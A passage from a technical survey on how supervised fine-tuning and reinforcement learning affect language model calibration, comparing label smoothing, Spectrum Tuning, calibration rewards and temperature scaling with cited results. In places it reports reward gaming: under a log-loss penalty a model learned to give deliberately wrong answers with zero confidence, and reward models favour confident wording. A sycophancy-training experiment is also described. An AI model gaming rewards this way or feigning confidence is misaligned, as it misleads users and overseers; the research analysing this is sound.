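$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\bigl[-\log\pi(y)\bigr] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ does not depend on the model, so lowering the loss lowers the forward KL. SFT is the simplest form of distribution matching because it needs only samples from $p$.

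The equation assumes an unlimited supply of fresh samples, but an instruction dataset usually has one response per prompt. In the earlier example of 100 questions that look alike to the model, A is right on 70 and B on 30. If the model treats them all the same, its lowest possible average loss is 0.61, which it reaches by giving A a probability of 0.7. If it memorises the individual prompts, it can give each recorded answer a probability of 1 and reduce the loss to zero, but its probabilities then no longer reflect how uncertain such questions are. If it carries that certainty over to new questions of the same kind and gives A a probability of 0.99, its average loss on them is 1.39.

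This danger arises mainly after the first pass through the data. During the first pass, every example is new to the model, so memorising one helps only if it also helps with later ones.

### Why instruction data can miscalibrate a model

Training on the responses may make a model overconfident. Suppose a developer generates them with another model that gives answer A a probability of 0.7 on some type of question, and keeps only the most likely answer. Every response to that type of question will then be A, and a model that fits this data exactly will give A a probability of 1. Mixing responses from several sources may help. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, found that fine-tuning on synthetic data from several sources can preserve more of the diversity of a model's outputs, but they did not study calibration.

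Repeated passes over the data also harmed calibration in most of Zhu and colleagues' instruction-tuning runs, but longer pretraining on a large, varied corpus improved it.

Miscalibration may also arise because the test questions are unlike the training data. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) give this explanation in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, using an earlier theorem about models on unfamiliar data. The theorem gives an upper limit on calibration error that includes the term $d/\sigma_{\min}$. Here $d$ is the number of features, the internal numbers a network uses to represent its input, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is close to zero when some features are nearly redundant. If two features always rise together in the training data, training cannot determine which one matters, and the model may rely on the wrong one when the two differ on a new question.

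Huang, Lu and Zeng rely on earlier studies for evidence that fine-tuning makes features less diverse, which would raise this limit. But a higher limit allows a larger error without causing one, and the theorem assumes a much simpler model than a language model. Their explanation is plausible but unproven.

*BaseCal* lists two more causes suspected in earlier work. The model may lose what it learned in pretraining, or the fine-tuning data may overlap with the pretraining data. Overlap could matter because further training on responses the model has already learned adds little new information and mostly raises its confidence.

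SFT can also change how well confidence ranks answers. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 12 confidence scores on six models before and after SFT for translation, question answering and math. It used the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how much average quality improves when the least confident outputs are discarded. Like AUROC, it depends only on the order of the scores. The ranking got worse in 112 of 216 cases and better in 104. Over ten training passes, the ratio sometimes dropped by as much as 0.29 from one pass to the next.

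However, the nearly even split may be an artefact. In all 18 combinations of model and task, the changes for average token probability and average token entropy have opposite signs and similar sizes. High probability normally goes with low entropy, so the study may have counted high entropy as high confidence, which would produce a fairly even split regardless of SFT's effect. Token probability alone ranked answers better after SFT in 13 of the 18 combinations.

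### Label smoothing

Label smoothing gives the recorded token a target probability of $1-\beta+\beta/K$ instead of 1, and every other token a target of $\beta/K$, where $K$ is the vocabulary size. With $\beta$ at 0.1, raising the recorded token's probability above about 0.9 increases the loss, so memorising an example no longer pushes the model towards certainty.

Smoothing deliberately makes the target wrong by taking a tenth of the probability and spreading it over the whole vocabulary, often more than 100,000 tokens. If the next token is truly "Paris" 70% of the time, the best probability under the smoothed loss is about 0.63. This has little effect on multiple-choice confidence when researchers rescale the options' probabilities to add up to 1, because the options get almost none of the spread-out tenth, and 0.63 out of 0.9 is again 0.7. The calibration benefit must therefore come mostly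 from how smoothing restrains training. Huang, Lu and Zeng show that smoothing acts roughly as a penalty on the gaps between the largest logit and the others, where logits are the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities.

They fine-tuned three base models on three instruction datasets, with and without smoothing, and tested them on MMLU with five solved examples in the prompt. The table gives ECE without smoothing, then with smoothing at $\beta = 0.1$.

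| Instruction dataset | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.134 / 0.094 | 0.113 / 0.073 | 0.343 / 0.125 |
| Tulu3Mixture | 0.096 / 0.028 | 0.050 / 0.012 | 0.341 / 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | 0.071 / 0.014 | 0.038 / 0.016 | 0.353 / 0.016 |

Smoothing lowered the average ECE from 0.171 to 0.044. MMLU accuracy fell by at most 0.8 percentage points and rose slightly in four of the nine cases. On ARC-Easy, ECE also fell in all nine cases, and accuracy fell by at most 1.0 point.

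The dataset also mattered for Mistral and Llama, since ordinary SFT on OpenHermes gave a lower ECE than smoothed SFT on Alpaca. This agrees with the finding by Zhu and colleagues that Alpaca is unusually harmful to calibration. Gemma's ECE, by contrast, was about 0.34 with every dataset unless the researchers used smoothing.

Smoothing helped the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama models much less than the 8-billion one. Huang, Lu and Zeng argue that a small network with a large vocabulary cannot easily concentrate its probability, so it has less overconfidence to correct. Gemma 2 2B does not easily fit this argument, because it is a small network with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and was still the most overconfident. Huang, Lu and Zeng point to Gemma's limit on the size of its logits, but shrinking large logits should make extreme confidence harder to reach.

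Huang, Lu and colleagues' (2026) follow-up, *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, shows how close smoothing comes to restoring the base model's calibration. It uses two translated MMLU-style tests: GlobalMMLU, in 42 languages with four options per question, and MMLU-ProX, in 29 languages with up to ten. The table gives ECE for the base model, ordinary SFT and smoothed SFT.

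| Model and instruction dataset | GlobalMMLU | MMLU-ProX |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, OpenHermes | 0.051 / 0.317 / 0.044 | 0.040 / 0.171 / 0.087 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Tulu3Mixture | 0.051 / 0.185 / 0.043 | 0.040 / 0.100 / 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B, OpenHermes | 0.041 / 0.053 / 0.043 | 0.150 / 0.132 / 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B, Tulu3Mixture | 0.041 / 0.066 / 0.046 | 0.150 / 0.129 / 0.107 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, OpenHermes | 0.023 / 0.071 / 0.032 | 0.143 / 0.159 / 0.153 |
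| Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu3Mixture | 0.023 / 0.073 / 0.038 | 0.143 / 0.163 / 0.148 |

On GlobalMMLU, every smoothed model had an ECE within 0.015 of its base model's. On MMLU-ProX, the smoothed Gemma models were still worse calibrated than their base, while the smoothed Mistral models were better calibrated than theirs. The Gemma base model got only 13.7% of the MMLU-ProX questions right, so its low ECE mainly reflects low confidence in answers it did not know. Smoothing never lowered average accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

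Ordinary SFT raised the models' confidence even in languages missing from the instruction data, such as Yoruba, where accuracy did not improve. The extra confidence in Yoruba therefore cannot come from facts learned during fine-tuning. Smoothing reduced it without any Yoruba examples.

Both studies measured confidence over answer options, so their results may not hold for free-form answers. A model that matched the smoothed target exactly would produce a random token about one time in ten, and only 12% of its 20-token answers would have no random tokens. Sampling at temperature 1, which semantic calibration requires, could therefore give poor results even if the model's multiple-choice confidence were well calibrated.

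### Spectrum Tuning

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, kept the ordinary log loss and changed the data. They collected more than 90 tasks that naturally have a range of answers, drawn from over 40 sources. Some tasks consist of one person's opinions or preferences, some of interchangeable texts such as poems in a given format, and some of random draws from a known distribution.

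Each training sequence starts with a description of a task, followed by many examples of its outputs in random order. Some outputs have an input, such as a survey question. The model trains only on the outputs:

1. For the first output, the model has only the description and any input. The log loss rewards it for spreading its probability over the possible outputs in the right proportions.
2. For later outputs, it can also use the earlier ones. After seeing several of a person's opinions, for example, it should adjust its predictions for the next.
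3. In about a fifth of the sequences, the researchers leave out the description and ignore the first output, so that the model learns to work from examples alone.

Sorensen and colleagues started from the base versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. The main runs made a single pass over about 38,800 sequences to avoid overfitting, and the test tasks came from separate sources. The table gives ECE for the base, instruct and Spectrum-tuned versions, in that order.

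| Test task | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's political opinions | 0.069 / 0.239 / 0.116 | 0.050 / 0.198 / 0.032 | 0.084 / 0.055 / 0.037 |
| A person's World Values Survey answers | 0.015 / 0.223 / 0.006 | 0.020 / 0.191 / 0.017 | 0.012 / 0.024 / 0.005 |
| A person's judgements in a number game | 0.029 / 0.163 / 0.015 | 0.026 / 0.108 / 0.027 | 0.024 / 0.017 / 0.028 |
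| A person's preferences between chatbot replies | 0.041 / 0.194 / 0.020 | 0.046 / 0.189 / 0.048 | 0.075 / 0.049 / 0.046 |
| Choices between flights | 0.040 / 0.271 / 0.011 | 0.035 / 0.228 / 0.038 | 0.070 / 0.038 / 0.046 |
| Mean | 0.039 / 0.218 / 0.034 | 0.035 / 0.183 / 0.032 | 0.053 / 0.037 / 0.032 |

The Spectrum-tuned model had the lowest ECE in 9 of the 15 comparisons and a lower ECE than the base model in 10. In four of the other five, its ECE was higher than the base model's by 0.004 or less, which may be noise. In the fifth, Gemma on political opinions, ECE rose from 0.069 to 0.116.

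The Gemma and Qwen instruct models were worse calibrated than their base models in all 10 comparisons, usually by a wide margin. Llama's instruct model, however, was better calibrated than its base model on four of the five tasks, so standard post-training does not always harm calibration on this kind of question. Spectrum Tuning's advantage over standard post-training is also much smaller for Llama.

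Log loss supports the ECE results. The Spectrum-tuned models had a lower log loss than their base models in 14 of the 15 comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy was about the same in 10 comparisons, so most of the improvement in log loss probably came from better probabilities. On the number game, which has two possible answers, assigning 50% to each answer would give a log loss of 0.69. The base models did worse than this, with log losses between 0.70 and 0.86, while the Spectrum-tuned models did better, with log losses between 0.62 and 0.64.

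In these tests, models predict what a person will think or choose, not what is true, so the results may not extend to factual questions. A separate test on draws from an urn came closest to an objective question because the correct probabilities are known. Sorensen and colleagues measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the true distribution. Spectrum Tuning reduced it from 0.071 to 0.021 for Gemma, from 0.059 to 0.051 for Qwen and from 0.124 to 0.032 for Llama. The instruct versions scored 0.185, 0.198 and 0.086, respectively.

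Spectrum Tuning also does not produce a normal chat assistant. On tests of general ability, the tuned models performed about as well as their base models and generally worse than the instruct versions. Their good calibration may therefore come partly from staying close to the base model. A fairer comparison with RLHF would need a model that is this well calibrated and also follows instructions as well as an instruct model.

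### Predicting events in Go programs

A small study of programs written in the language Go seems to point the other way. Several parts of a Go program can run at once, so the order of events may change from run to run. In *When the Next Step Is Not One Step*, Hapuarachchi (2026) ran each program five times and recorded which of six types of event came next at three points. The task was to predict that event from the source code and the most recent events.

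Hapuarachchi trained two LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 945 examples from 63 programs. One used ordinary cross-entropy on the events from individual runs, and the other added a forward KL term to that loss, computed from the frequencies observed over the five runs. The test used 798 events from 54 other programs, all based on real bugs. The last column gives the total variation distance, which is half the sum of absolute differences between the predicted and observed probabilities.

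| Predictor | ECE | Brier score, summed over event types | Log loss | Distance from observed frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event frequencies in the training data | 0.066 | 0.822 | 2.10 | 0.457 |
| Model without fine-tuning | 0.254 | 0.908 | 1.98 | 0.521 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.140 | 0.774 | 1.73 | 0.402 |
| Cross-entropy plus KL | 0.197 | 0.808 | 2.44 | 0.415 |

The added KL term made all four measures worse, but neither adapter predicted the events well. Assigning equal probability to the six event types would give a log loss of 1.79, only slightly worse than the cross-entropy adapter's and much better than the KL adapter's. The cross-entropy adapter was right 36.3% of the time and the KL adapter 33.6%, while always predicting the most common event would have been right 35.5% of the time.

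Each of the five runs supplied its own training label, so ordinary cross-entropy already pushed the model towards the observed frequencies. The comparison therefore also doesn't test matching a distribution against learning a single answer. The KL term gave more weight to these frequencies, which were unreliable. When Hapuarachchi ran programs about 100 times, the frequencies from five runs differed from those from all the runs by an average total variation distance of 0.24. The five-run frequencies were also too concentrated, with an average entropy of 1.02 bits instead of 1.40.

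A model that memorises such targets becomes overconfident. If an event happens 70% of the time, it will happen in all five runs in 17% of cases, and its target probability will then be 1. A model can average out these errors if it learns what similar programs have in common instead of fitting each one separately. The adapters trained for three passes. With cross-entropy, the training loss fell from 0.60 to 0.01, while the loss on the test programs rose from 0.468 after the first pass to 0.566 after the third.

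Hapuarachchi trained each adapter only once, so chance could explain some of the difference in ECE. The test programs also had a different mix of events from the training data. Goroutine creation, which starts a new concurrent task, made up 1.5% of the training labels but 21% of the test labels. The study is better evidence against memorising noisy frequencies than against distribution matching.

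### Which data and schedules preserve calibration?

An experiment in which the correct probabilities are known exactly supports this reading. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 instruction-following models to draw random numbers from named distributions, such as a normal distribution with a given mean and variance. They compared training on the correct probability of every possible next token with training on sampled numbers alone. The sampled numbers were 16 fresh draws per prompt in each of two passes.

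Both methods reduced the typical error of the generated numbers by a median factor of two to four, on 12 types of distribution that the models had not seen in training and on new settings of familiar types. With the same number of training updates, their results were statistically indistinguishable. Supplying full distributions is therefore not harmful in itself, and enough fresh samples can replace them.

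Baldelli and colleagues use "calibration" to mean agreement with a requested distribution, so their results do not show whether the models' confidence in their factual answers matches how often those answers are right. The training also substantially lowered scores on grade-school math. The researchers suspect that training on short, direct answers weakened the models' reasoning.

Sorensen and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the data matter. They applied their training method to tasks that test knowledge and ability, most of which have one right answer. After training on 3,900 sequences from these tasks, the models had an average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target distributions of 0.111, compared with 0.086 after training on the same number of sequences from the usual mix and 0.083 for the base models. The same loss and format thus moved the models away from the target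 distributions when the data lacked natural variation.

Fine-tuning on the full dataset reduced the instruct models' average divergence from 0.228 to 0.069, the same level reached when starting from the base models. On this measure, SFT on varied data can undo most of the narrowing caused by earlier post-training, though Sorensen and colleagues did not report whether it also restored calibration on factual questions.

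Two conditions for preserving calibration have the strongest evidence. The training responses to similar prompts should vary as much as the true answers do, and training should stop before the model memorises individual responses. Many responses per prompt help with both, but a broad dataset with one response per prompt can also work if the model sees enough similar prompts and cannot tell which answer belongs to which. Similarity between the training and test questions probably matters too, although Spectrum Tuning generalised to tasks from new sources. None of these experiments separately varied the number of responses per prompt, the number of training passes and the type of question while measuring ECE on factual answers, so the relative importance of these factors is uncertain.

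## Can reinforcement learning be changed so that it preserves calibration?

A rival view is that the content of the reward matters more than the choice between maximising a reward and matching a distribution. If developers rewarded accurate confidence as well as right answers, reinforcement learning might produce calibrated models without a switch to distribution matching. Several research groups have tested this by changing the reward while keeping the training algorithm mostly unchanged.

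### Rewarding accurate confidence

Suppose a model gives an answer that is right with probability $p$ and states a confidence of $q$. The right/wrong reward used in RLVR averages $p$ regardless of $q$, so training does not reward the model for reporting its uncertainty.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty on the stated confidence. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is $y - (q-y)^2$, and its average is

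$$p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero only when $q = p$, so the model does best by reporting the true probability. The average reward also rises with $p$, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If answer A is right 70% of the time, choosing it gives an average reward of 0.49 with a stated confidence of 0.7, 0.43 with 0.95 and 0.40 with 1. Choosing answer B, which is right 30% of the time, gives at most 0.09 on average.

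The method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Damani and colleagues prove that other proper scoring rules also work if the penalty is suitably bounded. Log loss is unbounded, and with it as the penalty, a model that reports its true probability of being correct earns a negative average reward whenever that probability is below about 0.65. The model can instead earn zero by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

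They demonstrated this with a task in which the model saw up to five random draws and had to predict the next one. With the Brier penalty, the model was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. With log loss, it learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. The log-loss version did not collapse in this way on ordinary factual questions, where it was only slightly less accurate and less well calibrated than the Brier version.

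### Results for stated confidence

Damani and colleagues used GRPO with no KL penalty to train the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often be uncertain. The table shows accuracy and the ECE of stated confidence on HotpotQA and on six question sets not used in training.

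| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right/wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right/wrong reward, plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the right/wrong reward, expected calibration error (ECE) equalled the error rate in both settings, which means the model was almost always nearly 100% confident. RLCR removed most of the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Its ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large.

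RLCR also asks the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty, but the reward accounts for most of the improvement. Adding the analysis to the model trained on right/wrong rewards lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while RLCR without the analysis had an ECE of 0.09. RLCR's benefit varied between models. In the same HotpotQA test, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct had an ECE of 0.38 with the right/wrong reward and 0.09 with RLCR, while Qwen3-8B had 0.36 and 0.23.

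These figures all measure stated confidence. Damani and colleagues report answer-token probabilities only for the model trained on right/wrong rewards, so we can't tell from their results whether RLCR improved token-level calibration. That model's token probabilities had an ECE of 0.36 on HotpotQA but an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above the 0.69 for RLCR's stated confidence. The token probabilities were much too high, but they still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

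### When a model never states low confidence

A calibration reward can only reinforce confidence values that the model produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that three reasoning models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, and usually gave one of a few high values even when they were wrong.

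They show that the rule Sinha and colleagues found for answers also holds for confidence values. The push towards each value equals its probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. Suppose a model is right half the time and states a confidence of either 0.95 or 0.5. The average Brier penalty is about 0.20 lower for 0.5. The push towards 0.5 is 0.051 if the model states it in half its responses, but only 0.002, about 25 times weaker, if it states it in 1% of them.

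This may explain why RLCR helped Qwen3-8B less. When Wang and colleagues trained that model with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier Math500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and the target confidence for each response is the average of the model's success rate on the question and the response's correctness (1 or 0). If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the target is 0.8 for the right ones and 0.3 for the wrong ones, so the targets average 0.6, the same as the success rate. Because 61% of the original targets are 0 or 1, the researchers then select an equal number of responses for each target value. The model learns to state the target confidence for every selected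 response, but it learns reasoning only from those that reached the right answer.

The targets for each question average to its success rate, so the best single confidence for that question stays the same under any strictly proper scoring rule. Selecting equal numbers of responses removes that guarantee, although Wang and colleagues report that calibration remained comparable. Across 16 benchmarks and five reinforcement learning methods, starting from CalibSFT lowered calibration error and better separated right answers from wrong ones, with similar accuracy. Here too, the improvement is in the confidence the model writes, not in its token probabilities, which the targets do not train.

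### Reward models that favour confident wording

Ordinary RLHF doesn't check responses against known correct answers, and its reward model may encourage overconfidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* tested this by adding a random confidence score out of 10 to responses, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10). The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the high-confidence version of an otherwise identical response, even when people had rejected that response.

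The paper proposes two changes to PPO. PPO-M trains the reward model further, so that it prefers high confidence on responses people chose and low confidence on those they rejected. PPO-C removes the stated confidence before scoring the response and then adds

$$2\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5),$$

where $\hat r$ is the score without the confidence, $\bar r$ is a running average of past scores and $s$ is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. High confidence raises the reward of an above-average response and lowers that of a below-average one.

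The next table averages the results for Llama-3-8B over six question sets on which it answered directly, without writing out its reasoning.

| Training | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| PPO | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| PPO with requests for confidence | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 0.33 | 0.54 |

The third row is the best evidence that the reward model's bias inflates confidence. In that run, some training prompts asked the model to state its confidence, so the unmodified reward model could reward high values. ECE was 0.05 higher than with ordinary PPO.

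According to the paper, ordinary PPO worsened calibration, but with Llama-3-8B, PPO had a lower ECE than SFT in 9 of 12 comparisons. Higher accuracy probably explains much of the lower ECE. On GSM8K with chain-of-thought, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26, so the model must have been almost fully confident both before and after.

PPO-M and PPO-C improved ECE but not AUROC, which stayed close to the 0.5 expected from chance. They seem to have lowered the model's confidence without making it much better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. PPO-C's adjustment is also not a proper scoring rule. It is linear in $s$, so the model maximizes its reward by stating a confidence of 1 for any above-average response and 0 for any below-average one. The paper studies only stated confidence and does not show whether either method improved token-level calibration.

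### Rewarding agreement with wrong answers

If the content of the reward determines calibration, rewarding errors should severely damage it. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B. Prompts contained a planted wrong answer, and the model earned a reward of 1 for agreeing with it, 0.2 for hedging and −1 for contradicting it. Confident wording earned up to another 0.5.

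After 750 training steps, token-level ECE on 1,000 MMLU questions was 0.103, compared with 0.097 before training and 0.099 after ordinary SFT on trivia questions. The increase of 0.006 from before training was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so the experiment did not show the collapse named in the paper's title.

Sahoo's experiment is a weak test of the rival view. The model often resisted the planted answers before training, and Sahoo suggests that training was too short to overcome this. A KL penalty also kept the model close to its starting point. Training rewarded agreement with a planted claim, but the test measured the probabilities of option letters, so the model could have become more sycophantic without changing its MMLU answers. Sahoo calls the starting model pretrained but attributes its resistance to instruction tuning, which suggests that earlier post-training may already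 have affected its calibration.

### Training without an answer key

RLCR, CalibSFT and similar methods require each answer to be marked right or wrong. This is easy for math problems and trivia, but most advice and essays cannot be marked automatically. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) tried to do without marked answers by rewarding the model's own confidence. The model writes ten chains of reasoning for each question. The method ranks them by the average gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at each position in the answer, then trains a reward model to give higher scores to the chains with the largest gaps.

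The study measured token-level calibration rather than stated confidence. On ARC-Easy, ECE for Gemma 2 2B fell from 0.161 to 0.051 after PPO but rose to 0.188 after DPO. On GSM8K, PPO with these self-generated preferences left ECE almost unchanged (0.122 before and 0.125 after), while PPO with an ordinary reward model raised it to 0.178.

The ARC-Easy result does not show that a model can learn calibration from its own confidence. Gemma was right 97% of the time, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.03 of its ECE, and the rest must have been underconfidence. A reward for higher confidence would reduce underconfidence. On questions where a model is overconfident, the same reward could make calibration worse, because it contains no independent information about whether the answer is true.

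### Stated confidence and sampled answers

A model can learn to state accurate confidence while its sampling probabilities remain badly calibrated, because adding a Brier penalty does not remove the pressure to concentrate on one answer. In the earlier example of 100 questions that look alike to the model, A is right on 70 and B on 30. RLCR's average reward is highest, at 0.49, when the model always answers A and states a confidence of 0.7. If the model answered A only 70% of the time and stated the right confidence for each answer, its average reward would be 0.37. The model with the highest reward therefore states perfectly calibrated confidence, but its samples all agree, so its semantic confidence is 1 while its accuracy is 0.7.

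In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained with RLCR stated different confidences for responses that gave the same answer, and that these values did not track how often its samples agreed. Damani and colleagues, however, found that stated confidence usually changed little when the model repeated its analysis of a fixed response, although it varied more when the model also reasoned through the question again. Some of that variation may be justified, since two chains of reasoning can reach the same answer with different amounts of support.

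Yu and colleagues instead train the model using agreement among its sampled answers. Their method, Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), generates several responses to each question and adds a second reward to the usual one for correctness. This second reward is the share of the other responses that agree with the answer if it is right, or disagree with it if it is wrong. The method measures confidence from the entropy of the sampled responses' meanings, so the model doesn't have to write a probability.

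Three models were trained on HotpotQA and tested on it and three other datasets. The table gives, in order, the averages across all four datasets for the starting model, ordinary RLVR and CSR.

| Model family | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.173 / 0.186 / 0.108 | 0.747 / 0.767 / 0.834 |
| Qwen | 0.259 / 0.258 / 0.111 | 0.788 / 0.782 / 0.868 |
| Mistral | 0.201 / 0.206 / 0.130 | 0.743 / 0.748 / 0.805 |

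These results show better calibration of semantic confidence, not of token probabilities or stated confidence. CSR also had a lower average ECE than RLCR for all three models, but the RLCR figures were based on stated confidence, so the comparison mixes two kinds of calibration.

Measured calibration also depends on how confidence is defined. Yu and colleagues define it as $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the sampled meanings. If 70% of samples mean A and 30% mean B, this gives a confidence of 0.54, whereas the share of the most common answer is 0.7. A model calibrated by that share would therefore look underconfident by $e^{-H}$.

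CSR's reward does not make calibrated sampling the best solution. Suppose the model's favourite answer is right with probability $p$, and its other answers are scattered and almost always wrong. If it gives the favourite with probability $s$, and both rewards have equal weight, the average total is

$$1 + (2p-1)s^2.$$

When $p$ is 0.7, the best $s$ is 1, and when $p$ is 0.3, the best $s$ is 0. The reward is therefore highest when the model is certain on questions it usually gets right and scatters its answers on those it usually gets wrong. This should separate right answers from wrong ones, which fits the higher AUROC, but it does not train the model to give an answer 70% of the time when that answer has a 70% chance of being right. The measured ECE was lower, but the reward does not guarantee this.

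### Rewards that target a distribution

Other researchers change the reward or the penalty so that reinforcement learning matches a chosen distribution. Xiao and colleagues, who diagnosed preference collapse, replace RLHF's KL penalty with an entropy bonus. Their objective is the average of

$$r(x) - \log\pi(x),$$

and its optimum gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, which matches the preference proportions implied by the reward model. This is the standard RLHF objective with $\beta = 1$ and a starting model that finds every text equally likely. Without a base model in the formula, random strings would also receive some probability, so the practical version considers only responses that resemble natural language.

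Compared with standard RLHF, the method reduced the KL divergence from the reward model's preferences by about 30% (to 1.57) for Llama-2-7B and about 40% (to 0.68) for OPT-1.3B. Both models were still far from matching those preferences. Even a model that matched them exactly could be badly calibrated on factual questions. Suppose 73.1% of people prefer the right answer to every question. The model would give each right answer a probability of 0.731, but its most common answer would always be right, so it would be underconfident by 0.269. If most people shared a misconception, it would be overconfident instead.

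*MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) lets the developer choose what share of responses should fall into each category, such as each language. The model writes a group of responses to each prompt. In the simplest version, the reward for a response is its category's target share minus that category's share of the group. If the target is 20% for each of five languages and half of the responses are in English, each English response gets −0.3. If one of 16 responses is in Hindi, it gets about 0.14. Other versions minimise forward KL, reverse KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and matched uneven targets more closely than the simple version.

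Kulkarni and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning, because Qwen3-4B wrote almost all its math solutions in English and a language missing from the group gets no reward. When they next rewarded only correctness, the model came to favour Chinese on GSM8K and Spanish on a set of competition problems. They added the MaD-RL reward to keep the languages in the requested proportions.

Although the paper's title refers to "calibrating" language models, its main measures are how closely the responses match the requested proportions and how accurate they are. A model can write in five languages equally often, as requested, and still give the same wrong answer with complete confidence in all of them.

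However, the same reward could be useful for calibration with a different target. The categories would be the possible answers, with a target of 1 for the verified answer and 0 for the others. Each response would then receive 1 if correct or 0 if not, minus the share of the group that gave the same answer. In the look-alike example, if the model gives A a probability of 0.9, A receives an average reward of 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 and B receives 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Training lowers the probability of A until it reaches 0.7, where both average rewards are zero. This works because training on the reward minimises the Brier score of the model's sampling probabilities, so the method would be both reinforcement learning and distribution matching.

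Kulkarni and colleagues used the same target for every prompt, so they did not test this. The choice of algorithm would also matter, because standard GRPO rescales the rewards for each question to have the same spread. This removes the information about how far the probabilities are from the target, so A's probability in the example would rise towards 1 again. Damani and colleagues left out this rescaling when they trained with RLCR.

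## How far do temperature scaling and other repairs restore base-model calibration?

A new reward requires another round of reinforcement learning. A developer who already has a tuned model may find it cheaper to correct the model's confidence afterwards. Temperature scaling is the standard way to do this. It divides all of a model's logits by one fitted number, $T$, which changes each probability $p_i$ to

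$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a $T$ below 1 makes them more extreme. Neither changes which option ranks first, so accuracy on multiple-choice questions stays the same.

### When one temperature is enough

If training raised every base probability to the power 2.5 and rescaled the results to add up to 1, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 for two answers would become 0.893 and 0.107. Setting the temperature $T$ to 2.5 would restore the base probabilities exactly for this and every other question, because training multiplied all the log odds by 2.5 and the temperature divides them by 2.5. RLHF would change probabilities in this way if each answer's reward rose in proportion to the log probability the starting model gave it.

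Rewards usually depend on other things, such as tone, so the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ shifts some answers more than others. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.5$, the reward added 2 to the log odds of answer A. The table shows three questions after this same shift, and then after all three are rescaled with the temperature that repairs the middle one.

| Base probability of A | After training | $T$ needed to restore it | Result with $T = 3.36$ |
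|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.900 | 10.97 | 0.658 |
| 0.70 | 0.945 | 3.36 | 0.700 |
| 0.90 | 0.985 | 1.91 | 0.777 |

A single temperature has to be a compromise, which leaves the model overconfident on the first question and underconfident on the third. If the reward puts B ahead instead, no temperature can restore the original order.

### One temperature for several tasks

Kadavath and colleagues used RLHF to train one of their own base models to be helpful and harmless, then tried temperature scaling on the result. The RLHF model's calibration looked very poor on three evaluations, but setting $T$ to 2.5 for all three largely fixed it. They also point to earlier work on gender bias, in which RLHF models scored much like a base model at a lower temperature. This suggests that in these cases RLHF had mostly sharpened the base model's probabilities. But the temperature scaling experiment was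 quick and was reported as calibration curves without ECE values. They also warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that temperature scaling cannot repair.

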